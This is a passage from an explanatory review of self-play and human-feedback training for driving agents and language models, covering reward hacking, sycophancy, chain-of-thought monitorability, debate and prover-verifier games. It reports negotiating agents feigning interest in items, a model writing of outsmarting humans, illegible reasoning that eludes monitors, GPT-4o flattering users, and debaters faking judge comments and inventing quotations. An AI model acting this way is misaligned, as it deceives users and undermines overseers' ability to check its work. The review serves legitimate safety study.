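The anchored agents left the road more often (1.4%, compared with 0.6% for self-play alone), which almost exactly offset the fall in collisions. Agents trained by self-play alone completed 96.7% of scenes without either kind of failure, compared with 96.8% for those with the 30-minute anchor. Half an hour of human data therefore made failures less dangerous to other people but not rarer overall. With 30 hours of data, agents completed 97.6% of scenes without either failure.

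Ten minutes was too little because, although at-fault collisions fell, total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9% and fewer scenes ended successfully. Beyond 30 minutes, at-fault collisions hardly changed, while total collisions kept falling slowly.

The anchored agents also remained less human-like than the imitation model. On the benchmark for realistic traffic, self-play alone scored 0.680, the 30-minute anchor raised this to 0.725, and more human data did not raise it further. The imitation model scored 0.755 but crashed more often, so resembling people on average evidently does not ensure driving safely among them.

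The advantage over imitation mostly disappeared in difficult traffic. In the 200 scenes where the agent's route crossed other people's paths most often, agents with at least 30 minutes of human data caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time, and the 52-day imitation model did so 2.7% of the time. These figures from Cornelisse and colleagues show a tie, although they write that their agents kept the same lead. Agents trained by self-play alone did worse, at 4.9%. The researchers suggest that the agents had too little practice with such encounters, because most recorded scenes contain few of them.

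The 30-minute figure doesn't include all the human data the agents used. They also practiced in up to 50,000 recorded scenes of nine seconds each, or 125 hours of traffic. The recordings supplied the maps, each road user's starting position, and a destination based on where that road user actually ended up. The agents never saw how people drove between those points, but the variety of scenes mattered a lot. With the same 30-minute anchor, agents caused collisions 14% of the time when they had only 10 scenes to practice in, compared with 0.7% when they had 50,000.

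Still, half an hour is very little compared with Hanabi, where more than 1,800 recorded games were too few for the methods tested. One likely reason is that many driving conventions, such as slowing down and leaving space, are simpler than Hanabi's codes and apply in nearly every scene, so even a small sample contains many examples of them.

### Recorded traffic as a test

The people in these tests were recordings, so they could not respond to the agent by braking, swerving, waving it through or becoming confused. This makes the tests too harsh in some ways and too lenient in others.

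It is too harsh because a recorded car will drive straight into a slower car ahead, where most real drivers would brake. The at-fault measure is largely meant to exclude such crashes, and they seem to have become more common with the anchor. Subtracting at-fault collisions from all collisions leaves 0.6% for self-play alone and 1.3% with the 30-minute anchor. The anchored agents drove more slowly, so recorded cars probably hit them from behind more often.

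But the same measure is too lenient toward an agent that surprises people. If the agent cuts in front of another car and is hit from behind, the collision doesn't count as its fault. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an article by a self-driving truck company, also warns that a cautious driver can break no law and still get hit from behind because other drivers expected something else. A test of human compatibility should be especially good at detecting this kind of mistake, but tests that use recorded traffic detect it poorly.

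Agents can also get better at driving among recorded traffic without becoming better drivers in general. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents only against recordings, which never responded to them, instead of against copies of themselves. These agents caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with recorded traffic, a lower rate than any agent in the table, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes with their own copies.

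In some tests, simple programs drove the other cars and kept a safe distance from the car ahead. In the 200 difficult scenes, the 30-minute anchor reduced at-fault collisions with these cars from 3.8% to 2.8%, a smaller improvement than with recordings, and it could be due to chance. These cars do react, but they follow a fixed path and don't negotiate, so they aren't good substitutes for people either.

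Real drivers might keep out of an aggressive agent's way, as people did in Overcooked, and the resulting drop in collisions would make the agent look safer than it is. A useful test would therefore also record who gave way, how hard people had to brake, and whether they felt safe.

### From simulation to real roads

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and say that claims about real roads must wait until someone transfers such policies to real vehicles. Cornelisse and colleagues also treat on-road performance as an open question. Sisask and colleagues consider their agents' collision rates too high for real traffic.

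A real car also has to work out where everything is. The agents in these three studies receive the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, although GIGAFLOW adds some noise. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) extends self-play to end-to-end driving, in which one system handles everything from sensor data to driving decisions. Such systems usually learn from human demonstrations, which cover a limited range of situations.

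PlusAI already combines self-play with human data for its trucks. Its system starts from over 7 million miles of expert driving, and self-play adds practice with rare dangers, such as 60% of the simulated drivers trying to change lanes at once. A separate safety layer checks each planned path before the truck follows it. The company says its system's driving safety is "moving beyond human capability", but its article gives no road-test results to support this.

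## Language models that train on problems they set or check themselves

In Go, the opponent creates new problems in every game, and the rules determine who wins. A language model learning mathematics or programming has no built-in source of problems or measure of success, so researchers who want to train one by self-play must supply both. Some have two copies of a model play a language game, such as a negotiation, and use the score as the reward. Others have one model invent tasks and attempt them, and a checker, usually a program that runs code or compares answers, tests each attempt.

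Nearly all of these systems begin with a model that has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which began with random weights. Researchers often describe such training as using "zero data", but the "zero" refers only to the training that comes after this head start. The head start is hard to do without because a network that writes random letters would never solve a problem and so would never earn a reward, much like a random player in StarCraft II.

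### Negotiating agents whose language drifted

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) introduced the game about dividing books, hats and balls that Liao and colleagues later adapted. They first trained a small network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they had it practice against a copy of itself, with the value of the items it got as the reward. When both copies learned, their messages drifted away from human language.

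The reward depends only on the deal, so a message has to make sense only to the other copy, as with the private color codes in Hanabi. If both copies come to write "hat hat hat" for "I want three hats", neither loses points for it.

To fix this, the researchers froze one copy, so that the learning agent always negotiated with a partner that still wrote like a person. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they also trained the agent to imitate the human dialogues again.

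This kept the agent's English good enough to negotiate with people, but it didn't make the agent a better negotiator overall. Against the frozen partner, it averaged 7.1 points out of 10 to the partner's 4.2. With people, it averaged 4.3, compared with 4.7 for the agent that only imitated. It scored slightly higher than the imitating agent when there was a deal, but only 67% of its negotiations ended in one, compared with 77% for the imitating agent. Adding a search that simulated the rest of the conversation raised its average to 4.6, more than the 4.2 its human partners got, but only 57% of those negotiations ended in a deal.

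The agents trained for reward tended to repeat the same demand in different words. This worked on the frozen partner, which was too willing to compromise, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. Some agents also learned to feign interest in a worthless item so they could "concede" it later. Training against a frozen human model can therefore preserve an agent's language and still lead it to learn the wrong tactics.

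### Why GPT-3.5 kept to English

In each of up to ten rounds of self-play, Liao and colleagues had two copies of GPT-3.5 play 500 games and trained the model to imitate the dialogues that scored above average. Its scores with people rose to 2.5 times the original level in a common-payoff game and 6 times in a mixed-motive game, even though the main experiments used no human examples or frozen partner.

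The messages remained understandable, and the share that misstated an item's value, proposed an impossible division or contradicted an earlier agreement fell from 24% to 4% in the common-payoff game and from 27% to 6% in the mixed-motive game. The rate of deals with people rose from 33% to 64% in the first game and from 13% to 77% in the second.

Starting from human language probably explains much of the difference from 2017. The earlier network had learned its English from a few thousand short negotiations. GPT-3.5 had learned from far more text, and its first practice games were already in English. Since the training only imitated the best of these games, it mostly reinforced English. English was already good enough for dividing a few hats, and a new code could spread only if it appeared by chance and scored better.

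Liao and colleagues suggest other explanations but didn't test them. One is that ten rounds were too few for the copies to develop private habits. This seems doubtful as a full explanation, because each run had 5,000 games, slightly more than the 4,086 simulated conversations that Lewis and colleagues used. But Lewis and colleagues' agents changed after every conversation, which gave them many more chances to drift. Another explanation is that a model trained on the writing of many people can imitate many kinds of partner, so practicing with a copy is a little like practicing with the varied population in Fictitious Co-Play.

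There were still some signs of drift. In the mixed-motive game, the dialogues became shorter and used fewer different words. In the common-payoff game, they became much longer, and people sometimes failed to read the messages in full. Scores with people in that game also started to fall before the tenth round. A human start seems to have slowed the drift, but the experiment was too short to show that a human start would prevent it.

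### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: rewarding only the answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek applied a simpler kind of training on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any examples of reasoning written for the purpose. People, rather than the model, supplied the questions, along with answers or tests. The model worked out for itself how to get from each question to an answer, and a program checked its work.

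R1-Zero writes a chain of thought, meaning the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. In training, it wrote 16 attempts at each question. The reward counted whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning stood between the required markers, but not what the reasoning said. The algorithm then compared the attempts with each other:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

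where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. Training makes attempts with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less so. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all have the right format, each correct one gets about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to learn from the comparison.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model learned to write longer chains of thought in which it checked and corrected its work, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

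DeepSeek attributes much of its success to the base model, which had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and electronic books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning made the good ones more common. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so humans did not write all of the base model's training text.

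The resulting chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The base model had learned mostly from these two languages, and the reward did not favor keeping to one. Training included a very weak KL penalty, but its anchor policy was replaced by the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Because this anchor moved with the model, unlike the fixed human anchor in Diplodocus, it could not keep the model near human writing for long.

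### What R1 changed, and what it cost

DeepSeek then trained a second model, R1, to be more pleasant to use. The researchers collected R1-Zero's solutions to thousands of problems and kept those that were correct and reasonably readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, another DeepSeek model rewrote more that way, and people checked the results. The base model learned to imitate these examples before reinforcement learning began.

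The reinforcement learning also had an extra reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

If a question was in English, a solution that was 80% English and 20% Chinese would earn 0.8. Later stages added about 800,000 examples and rewards for helpfulness and safety.

The table shows percentage scores at four points. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

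| Model or stage | AIME | CNMO | GPQA | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| R1 after the readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| R1 after reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

After training on the readable examples, the model scored 19 points lower on AIME than R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this drop to the small number of examples, and further training more than made up for it. But the final R1 scored below R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA. The training stages differed in too many ways to tell how much of that loss was due to making the output readable.

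DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a smaller model. Without the reward, the model's chains of thought mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept them in one language, with about the same mathematics scores and slightly lower coding scores.

R1 writes "I" while it reasons more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust R1 too much, since the style comes from the examples and doesn't show that the model thinks like a person.

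### Absolute Zero: a model that writes its own problems

R1-Zero still needed people to collect its questions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed this step by having one language model act as both "proposer" and "solver", with ordinary Python software as the checker. Each task consists of a program, an input and the output the program produces. As solver, the model sees only part of the task and has to work out the rest.

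Take a program that doubles a number and adds 1. The solver may get the program and the input 3, and have to predict the output, 7. It may get the program and the output 7, and have to find an input that produces it. Or it may get several inputs and outputs with a short description, and have to write a program that also works on pairs it hasn't seen. The training loop has four steps:

1. The proposer looks at some earlier tasks and writes a different one.
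2. Python runs the program to find the correct output. It rejects programs that fail, use certain risky software packages, or give different results when run twice.
3. The solver attempts the task, and Python checks its answer.
4. The algorithm updates the model on both its proposals and its solutions.

The solver gets 1 for a correct answer. If s is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, the proposer gets

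1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

A task that the solver manages one time in eight therefore earns the proposer 0.875, and one that it manages seven times in eight earns 0.125. The formula gives the most to tasks that the solver can only just manage, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring moderate difficulty. This reward serves the same purpose as an equally strong opponent in Go, because the proposer has to set harder tasks as the solver improves. The solver can't gain from using a private code, because Python checks its answers and can't interpret such a code.

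The researchers started the process with one program that returns its input unchanged. They tested the trained models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems. The table compares their method with the best earlier method that used the same starting model and human-curated problems.

| Starting model | Further training | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
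| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 curated problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 curated problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasize that their best model beat the previous best by 1.8 points overall (50.4 to 48.6), but the two models had different starting points. Curated problems worked better when training started from the general model. Absolute Zero did much better when training started from the coding model, although the curated problems in that comparison were about programming and so gave little help with mathematics. The most impressive result is the 15-point gain in mathematics from practicing only on code.

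Better starting models also gained more. The overall score rose by 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and by 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-curated problems. Learning to propose good tasks made only a small difference: when the researchers trained the solver but only prompted the proposer, the general model's overall score was 1.4 points lower.

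The Llama model also wrote some disturbing chains of thought. In one, it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need human oversight. They report several cases but not how often they occurred, or whether the model wrote such things before the training. A model trained on a great deal of science fiction can write such a sentence without having any such plan. But the reward would not have discouraged these chains of thought, because Python checks only the answer.

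### Self-play training in 2026

Much of the later work tries to choose better tasks. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for tasks that would change the solver's network in the same direction as a set of reference tasks, rather than for difficulty alone. On average, it beat Absolute Zero's method in both programming and mathematics. But the reference tasks in the programming experiments came from outside the system, so the method partly returns to using chosen data.

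When the same method was used in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, the proposer could earn rewards by copying the references it saw, which were proofs the solver had already found. Giving more weight to new tasks reduced the copying. The system then proved as many problems as one that rewarded difficulty, with 40% less computing time.

*Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to long tasks in which a model must take many actions in a simulated environment. It starts from Qwen3-4B, a small pretrained model, and uses no human-written tasks or demonstrations. When the proposer wrote each task in one go, the solver's scores on four benchmark measures ranged from 4.8 to 59.3. When the proposer interacted with the environment and its tasks included subtasks, the scores ranged from 39.3 to 84.3. The lowest score rose the most, from 4.8 to 42.9. So for long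 tasks, how the proposer works can matter much more than it did in Absolute Zero.

Other systems have no independent checker. R-Zero marks an answer as correct if most of the solver's attempts agree on it, so it rewards mistakes that most attempts share. KataGo's copies had a similar problem with ring-shaped groups. *SPADE* (2026) notes that R-Zero's improvement levels off, and that a later system kept improving for longer by basing its problems on pretraining text.

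*G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended tasks that have no single correct answer. One part of the system looks for the model's weak spots and writes hints, and the other learns to answer equally well without them. The paper concludes that models can improve in a way "completely independent of human ground truth". This claim is too strong, because the system is built on language models, whose standard for a good answer comes largely from human writing.

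### Whether the reasoning stays readable

Readable reasoning matters more when a model acts on its own than when it solves a mathematical problem, because people can check a mathematical answer without reading how the model found it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning in human language gives people a chance to notice a model's intention to misbehave before or while it acts on it. They also warn that this chance is imperfect and may be fragile.

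Training that rewards only outcomes can make a model's reasoning harder for people to read, for the same reason that the negotiating agents' language drifted. Only the model needs to understand its reasoning to earn the reward. If a strange phrase helps it reach the right answer, training reinforces the phrase, whether or not a person could follow it.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave a clear final answer. A user who saw only that answer would not know that the reasoning was illegible. R1 had this problem despite its readable examples and language reward, so those measures did not fully solve it. Claude models were notably more readable, so illegible reasoning isn't an unavoidable result of learning to reason.

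It is less clear whether the strange text is useful. When a model was given only the readable parts of its own reasoning, its accuracy dropped sharply, which suggests that it was using the rest. Reasoning was also less readable on harder questions. But among repeated attempts at the same question, the less readable ones were no more likely to succeed. Training may therefore have reinforced the strange text by chance, in which case removing it might not reduce accuracy much.

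Training details also affect how readable a model's reasoning is. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, researchers further trained smaller models derived from R1 on mathematics. Several setups produced high accuracy but nonsensical reasoning, especially those with a high sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. The random words may have remained simply because they didn't stop the model from reaching the right answer.

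This affects models as well as human readers. Developers often use a cheaper, weaker model to monitor a stronger one, and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* argues that strong models should therefore write reasoning that weaker ones can follow. A very concise chain of thought may be efficient but leave out steps the weaker model needs.

The newest models are becoming harder to oversee through their reasoning. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Their finding covers advanced models in general, which learn in many ways besides self-play, so it doesn't show that outcome-based training is the cause.

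Reasoning can also become harder to monitor when it gets shorter. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones more often solve difficult tasks without writing out intermediate steps. They attributed this partly to greater ability and partly to the models' design, training methods and efforts to save computation. In earlier OpenAI work, a fairly small model that reasoned at length sometimes matched a stronger one that wrote little. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power, so companies handling millions of requests have a financial reason to prefer models that write less.

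## Human judgment as a training signal for language models

A program can run code or check a sum, but it can't tell whether advice is wise or whether a summary leaves out what matters. To train language models on tasks like advising and summarizing, developers use people's judgments of the models' answers. Because the reward comes from people, this training may produce a model that works well with them, but the model can also learn to win approval without becoming more useful.

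### From comparisons to a reward

Developers usually begin with a model that already imitates good answers. Training from human feedback then has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. The developers collect many of these comparisons.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and training adjusts the scores until the first formula below fits the comparisons as closely as possible.
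3. The language model practices by reinforcement learning, with the reward model standing in for the person. It learns to maximize the second formula.

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

average r(answer) − λ × KL(policy, earlier model)

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, the reward model predicts that a person would choose A 88% of the time. Elo ratings turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. Developers need the reward model because reinforcement learning requires scores for far more answers than people have time to read.

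The earlier model is the anchor policy in the second formula, as the cloned human policy is in Diplomacy. The KL penalty keeps the new model's answers similar to the ones people compared, for which the reward model's scores are most reliable.

### Why feedback can take a model past its teachers

Behavior cloning rewards a model for doing what people did, so it doesn't train the model to do better. Training on human feedback only requires people to recognize good work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip with controls that would be unnatural for a person. People can see whether the robot did a backflip even though they couldn't demonstrate the right commands.

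Human feedback lets people train a model on tasks they can't do themselves, as long as they can check the result. This is similar to the distinction in computer science between problems a computer can solve quickly (the class P) and problems whose answers it can check quickly (the class NP). A large sudoku, for example, may take very long to solve, but checking a completed one is easy.

Human judgment, rather than human demonstrations, therefore sets the upper limit on performance. If the people comparing two proofs can't find the mistake in one of them, the reward model can't learn to penalize it, and training may reward the language model as much for a convincing mistake as for a correct proof.

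### Optimizing the reward model too far

Even where people judge well, the reward model only approximates their judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model trains against an imperfect reward model for too long. This would have taken a huge number of human ratings, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimized language models against those, and checked the results with the gold model.

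The gold score first rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the gain over the starting model followed

gain = d × (α − β log d), where d = √KL(policy, starting model).

The constants α and β depend on factors such as the reward model's size. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain returns to zero at exp(α/β), where d is 2.7 times as large. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the whole improvement disappears once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. A developer who sees only the reward model's score may not notice, because that score can keep rising while the gold score falls.

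Some newer methods train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the same formula fits these methods. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not solve the problem. More comparisons should help, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how much.

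The effect can be severe on tasks with known answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school mathematics with only a checking model's score as the reward. They continued each round of training until fewer than 20% of the model's solutions were correct. They then trained the checking model on those solutions, and in later rounds accuracy generally took longer to collapse.

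### The flattering GPT-4o update

An OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

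The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI writes that these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but can favor agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

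User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that removes the user ratings but keeps the other changes, so the ratings may have contributed less than OpenAI suggested. The trial is better evidence that people can approve of a model that does not cooperate with them usefully, because users preferred a model that the company soon judged harmful enough to withdraw. Someone who is angry at a friend, for example, may enjoy being told they are right, and they rate the answer before they see what happens when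 they act on it.

In Hanabi, people's preferences helped distinguish between partners with similar scores. Those agents weren't trained to be liked, so they hadn't learned to exploit the ratings, but a chatbot trained on ratings can learn to do so.

### How debate is supposed to work

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to judge answers they couldn't assess alone. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. This makes debate a two-player zero-sum game, which the copies can learn by self-play.

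In the researchers' example, two debaters argue about where a person should go on vacation. The first suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person doesn't have to consider every fact about both places, because each debater picks the objection most likely to change the decision.

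The same approach would let a beginner judge a Go move by AlphaZero. The beginner can't evaluate the move directly, but a second copy of AlphaZero can show the best reply, the first copy can answer it, and so on until the game ends and anyone can count the score.

The researchers also prove that if both sides in an idealized debate play as well as possible, a computer program that judges in a reasonable (polynomial) time can settle any question in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the judge can settle only questions in NP.

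Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are up to about a million. The opponent thinks the total is wrong, so the debater has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too. The opponent picks that half, and the debater has to divide it again. After 20 rounds only one number is left. The judge checks whether it is prime, and a debater who gave a false total loses.

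This guarantee does not ensure honesty when the judge is a person. An equilibrium policy doesn't lose on average, as in any two-player zero-sum game, but here "losing" means failing to convince the judge, so the best policy is honest only if honesty is the best way to convince people. Irving and colleagues therefore rest their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show where it holds.

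The theorem also assumed that an honest debater could carry out an exponential number of steps, which is far beyond any real computer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if a dishonest one can use exponentially many. This removes one obstacle, but it doesn't show that people would be good judges.

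### Whether debate helps a judge

The first experiment by Irving and colleagues used a program as the judge. The debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit and revealed it one pixel at a time, while the judge saw only those pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Unlike statements in English, however, the revealed pixels could not be false.

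Later researchers tested debates about short stories. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters by self-play and found that an AI judge then answered questions about the stories more accurately. The judge could see only the passages that the debaters quoted. A debater can help the judge just by finding the right passage, so these experiments partly test how well the debaters find evidence.

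Many studies compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that earlier comparisons were flawed because the judge's accuracy is a fair measure of debate but not of consultancy.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the advantage of hidden information by showing the judge the whole problem. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, another copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, the proposer also chose its own answer, so it didn't have to defend one it thought was wrong.

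Debate improved the judge's performance in three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. With only five pairs, this explanation is tentative. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement brought no measurable improvement. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an updated account by Elasky and colleagues, adds mathematics problems and concludes that debate helps once the judge is capable enough.

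*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 507 decisions by human judges across several experiments. Each person chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers selected participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. AI models also judged the debates.

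| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, by vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who talked to a single AI arguing for one side went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance.

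This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Guessing would give 50%, and with only about 90 individual judges, 57.6% isn't clearly better. These judges also started below 50%, so a debate that confused them into guessing would have improved their score. The difference between 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy could also be due to chance. Voting produced a better final score, but group discussion added nothing to what people had gained from reading the debate.

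The AI judges had less room to improve because most already knew many of the answers, but that doesn't fully explain their results. When Carro and colleagues instructed half of the judges to hold false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 still didn't benefit.

Style may also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the instructions for writing debate speeches keep the evidence and conclusion the same and let only the style vary.

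### Training a model through debate

In most of these experiments, the debaters had not been trained to win. Training could make them more honest or better at fooling the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on difficult mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One model learned to play both solver and critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solver's final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it accepted the solution six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

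Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. It added fake comments from the judge or the critic to its solutions, and by 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, though the peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training with the correct answers as the reward reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more in practice than raising it, because developers without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

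However, the critic did not become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit it to 50 to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable but made no difference with the ordinary judge.

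Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They cite a similar experiment by other researchers in which the solver's accuracy improved but the critic exploited the judge with false objections. Their judge was also an AI model, and mathematics has clear right answers, so it is unclear how the method would work with people judging questions of value.

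*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) lists what developers would have to show before relying on debate to prevent an AI from sabotaging research. The AI must have become good at debate, and being good at debate must make it mostly honest. It must then stay honest once deployed, in a setting that can tolerate some errors. The 2026 results give some evidence that being good at debate makes the solver mostly honest, but the critic is a counterexample.

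### Prover-verifier games

Debate gives the judge an opponent's objections, whereas a prover-verifier game trains a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues showed why this might be necessary by training a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics with a reward only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, much like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning.

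OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes an experiment in which contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each of a language model's solutions was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on the more optimized solutions as on the less optimized ones.

The game has a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which had about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. Each round has two stages:

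1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using known answers and solutions from all earlier rounds.
2. The prover practices two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

A trick that fools the verifier in one round becomes training data in the next, so the sneaky prover needs a new one. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejecting every incorrect solution that a similar prover could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of an idealized version of the game has this property, but they can't guarantee that training reaches it.

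After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the starting model. The prover also solved more problems than at the start, but it improved only about half as much as with training for correctness alone. The researchers call this shortfall a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that accuracy in the original experiment was about 60% with the game and 80% without it.

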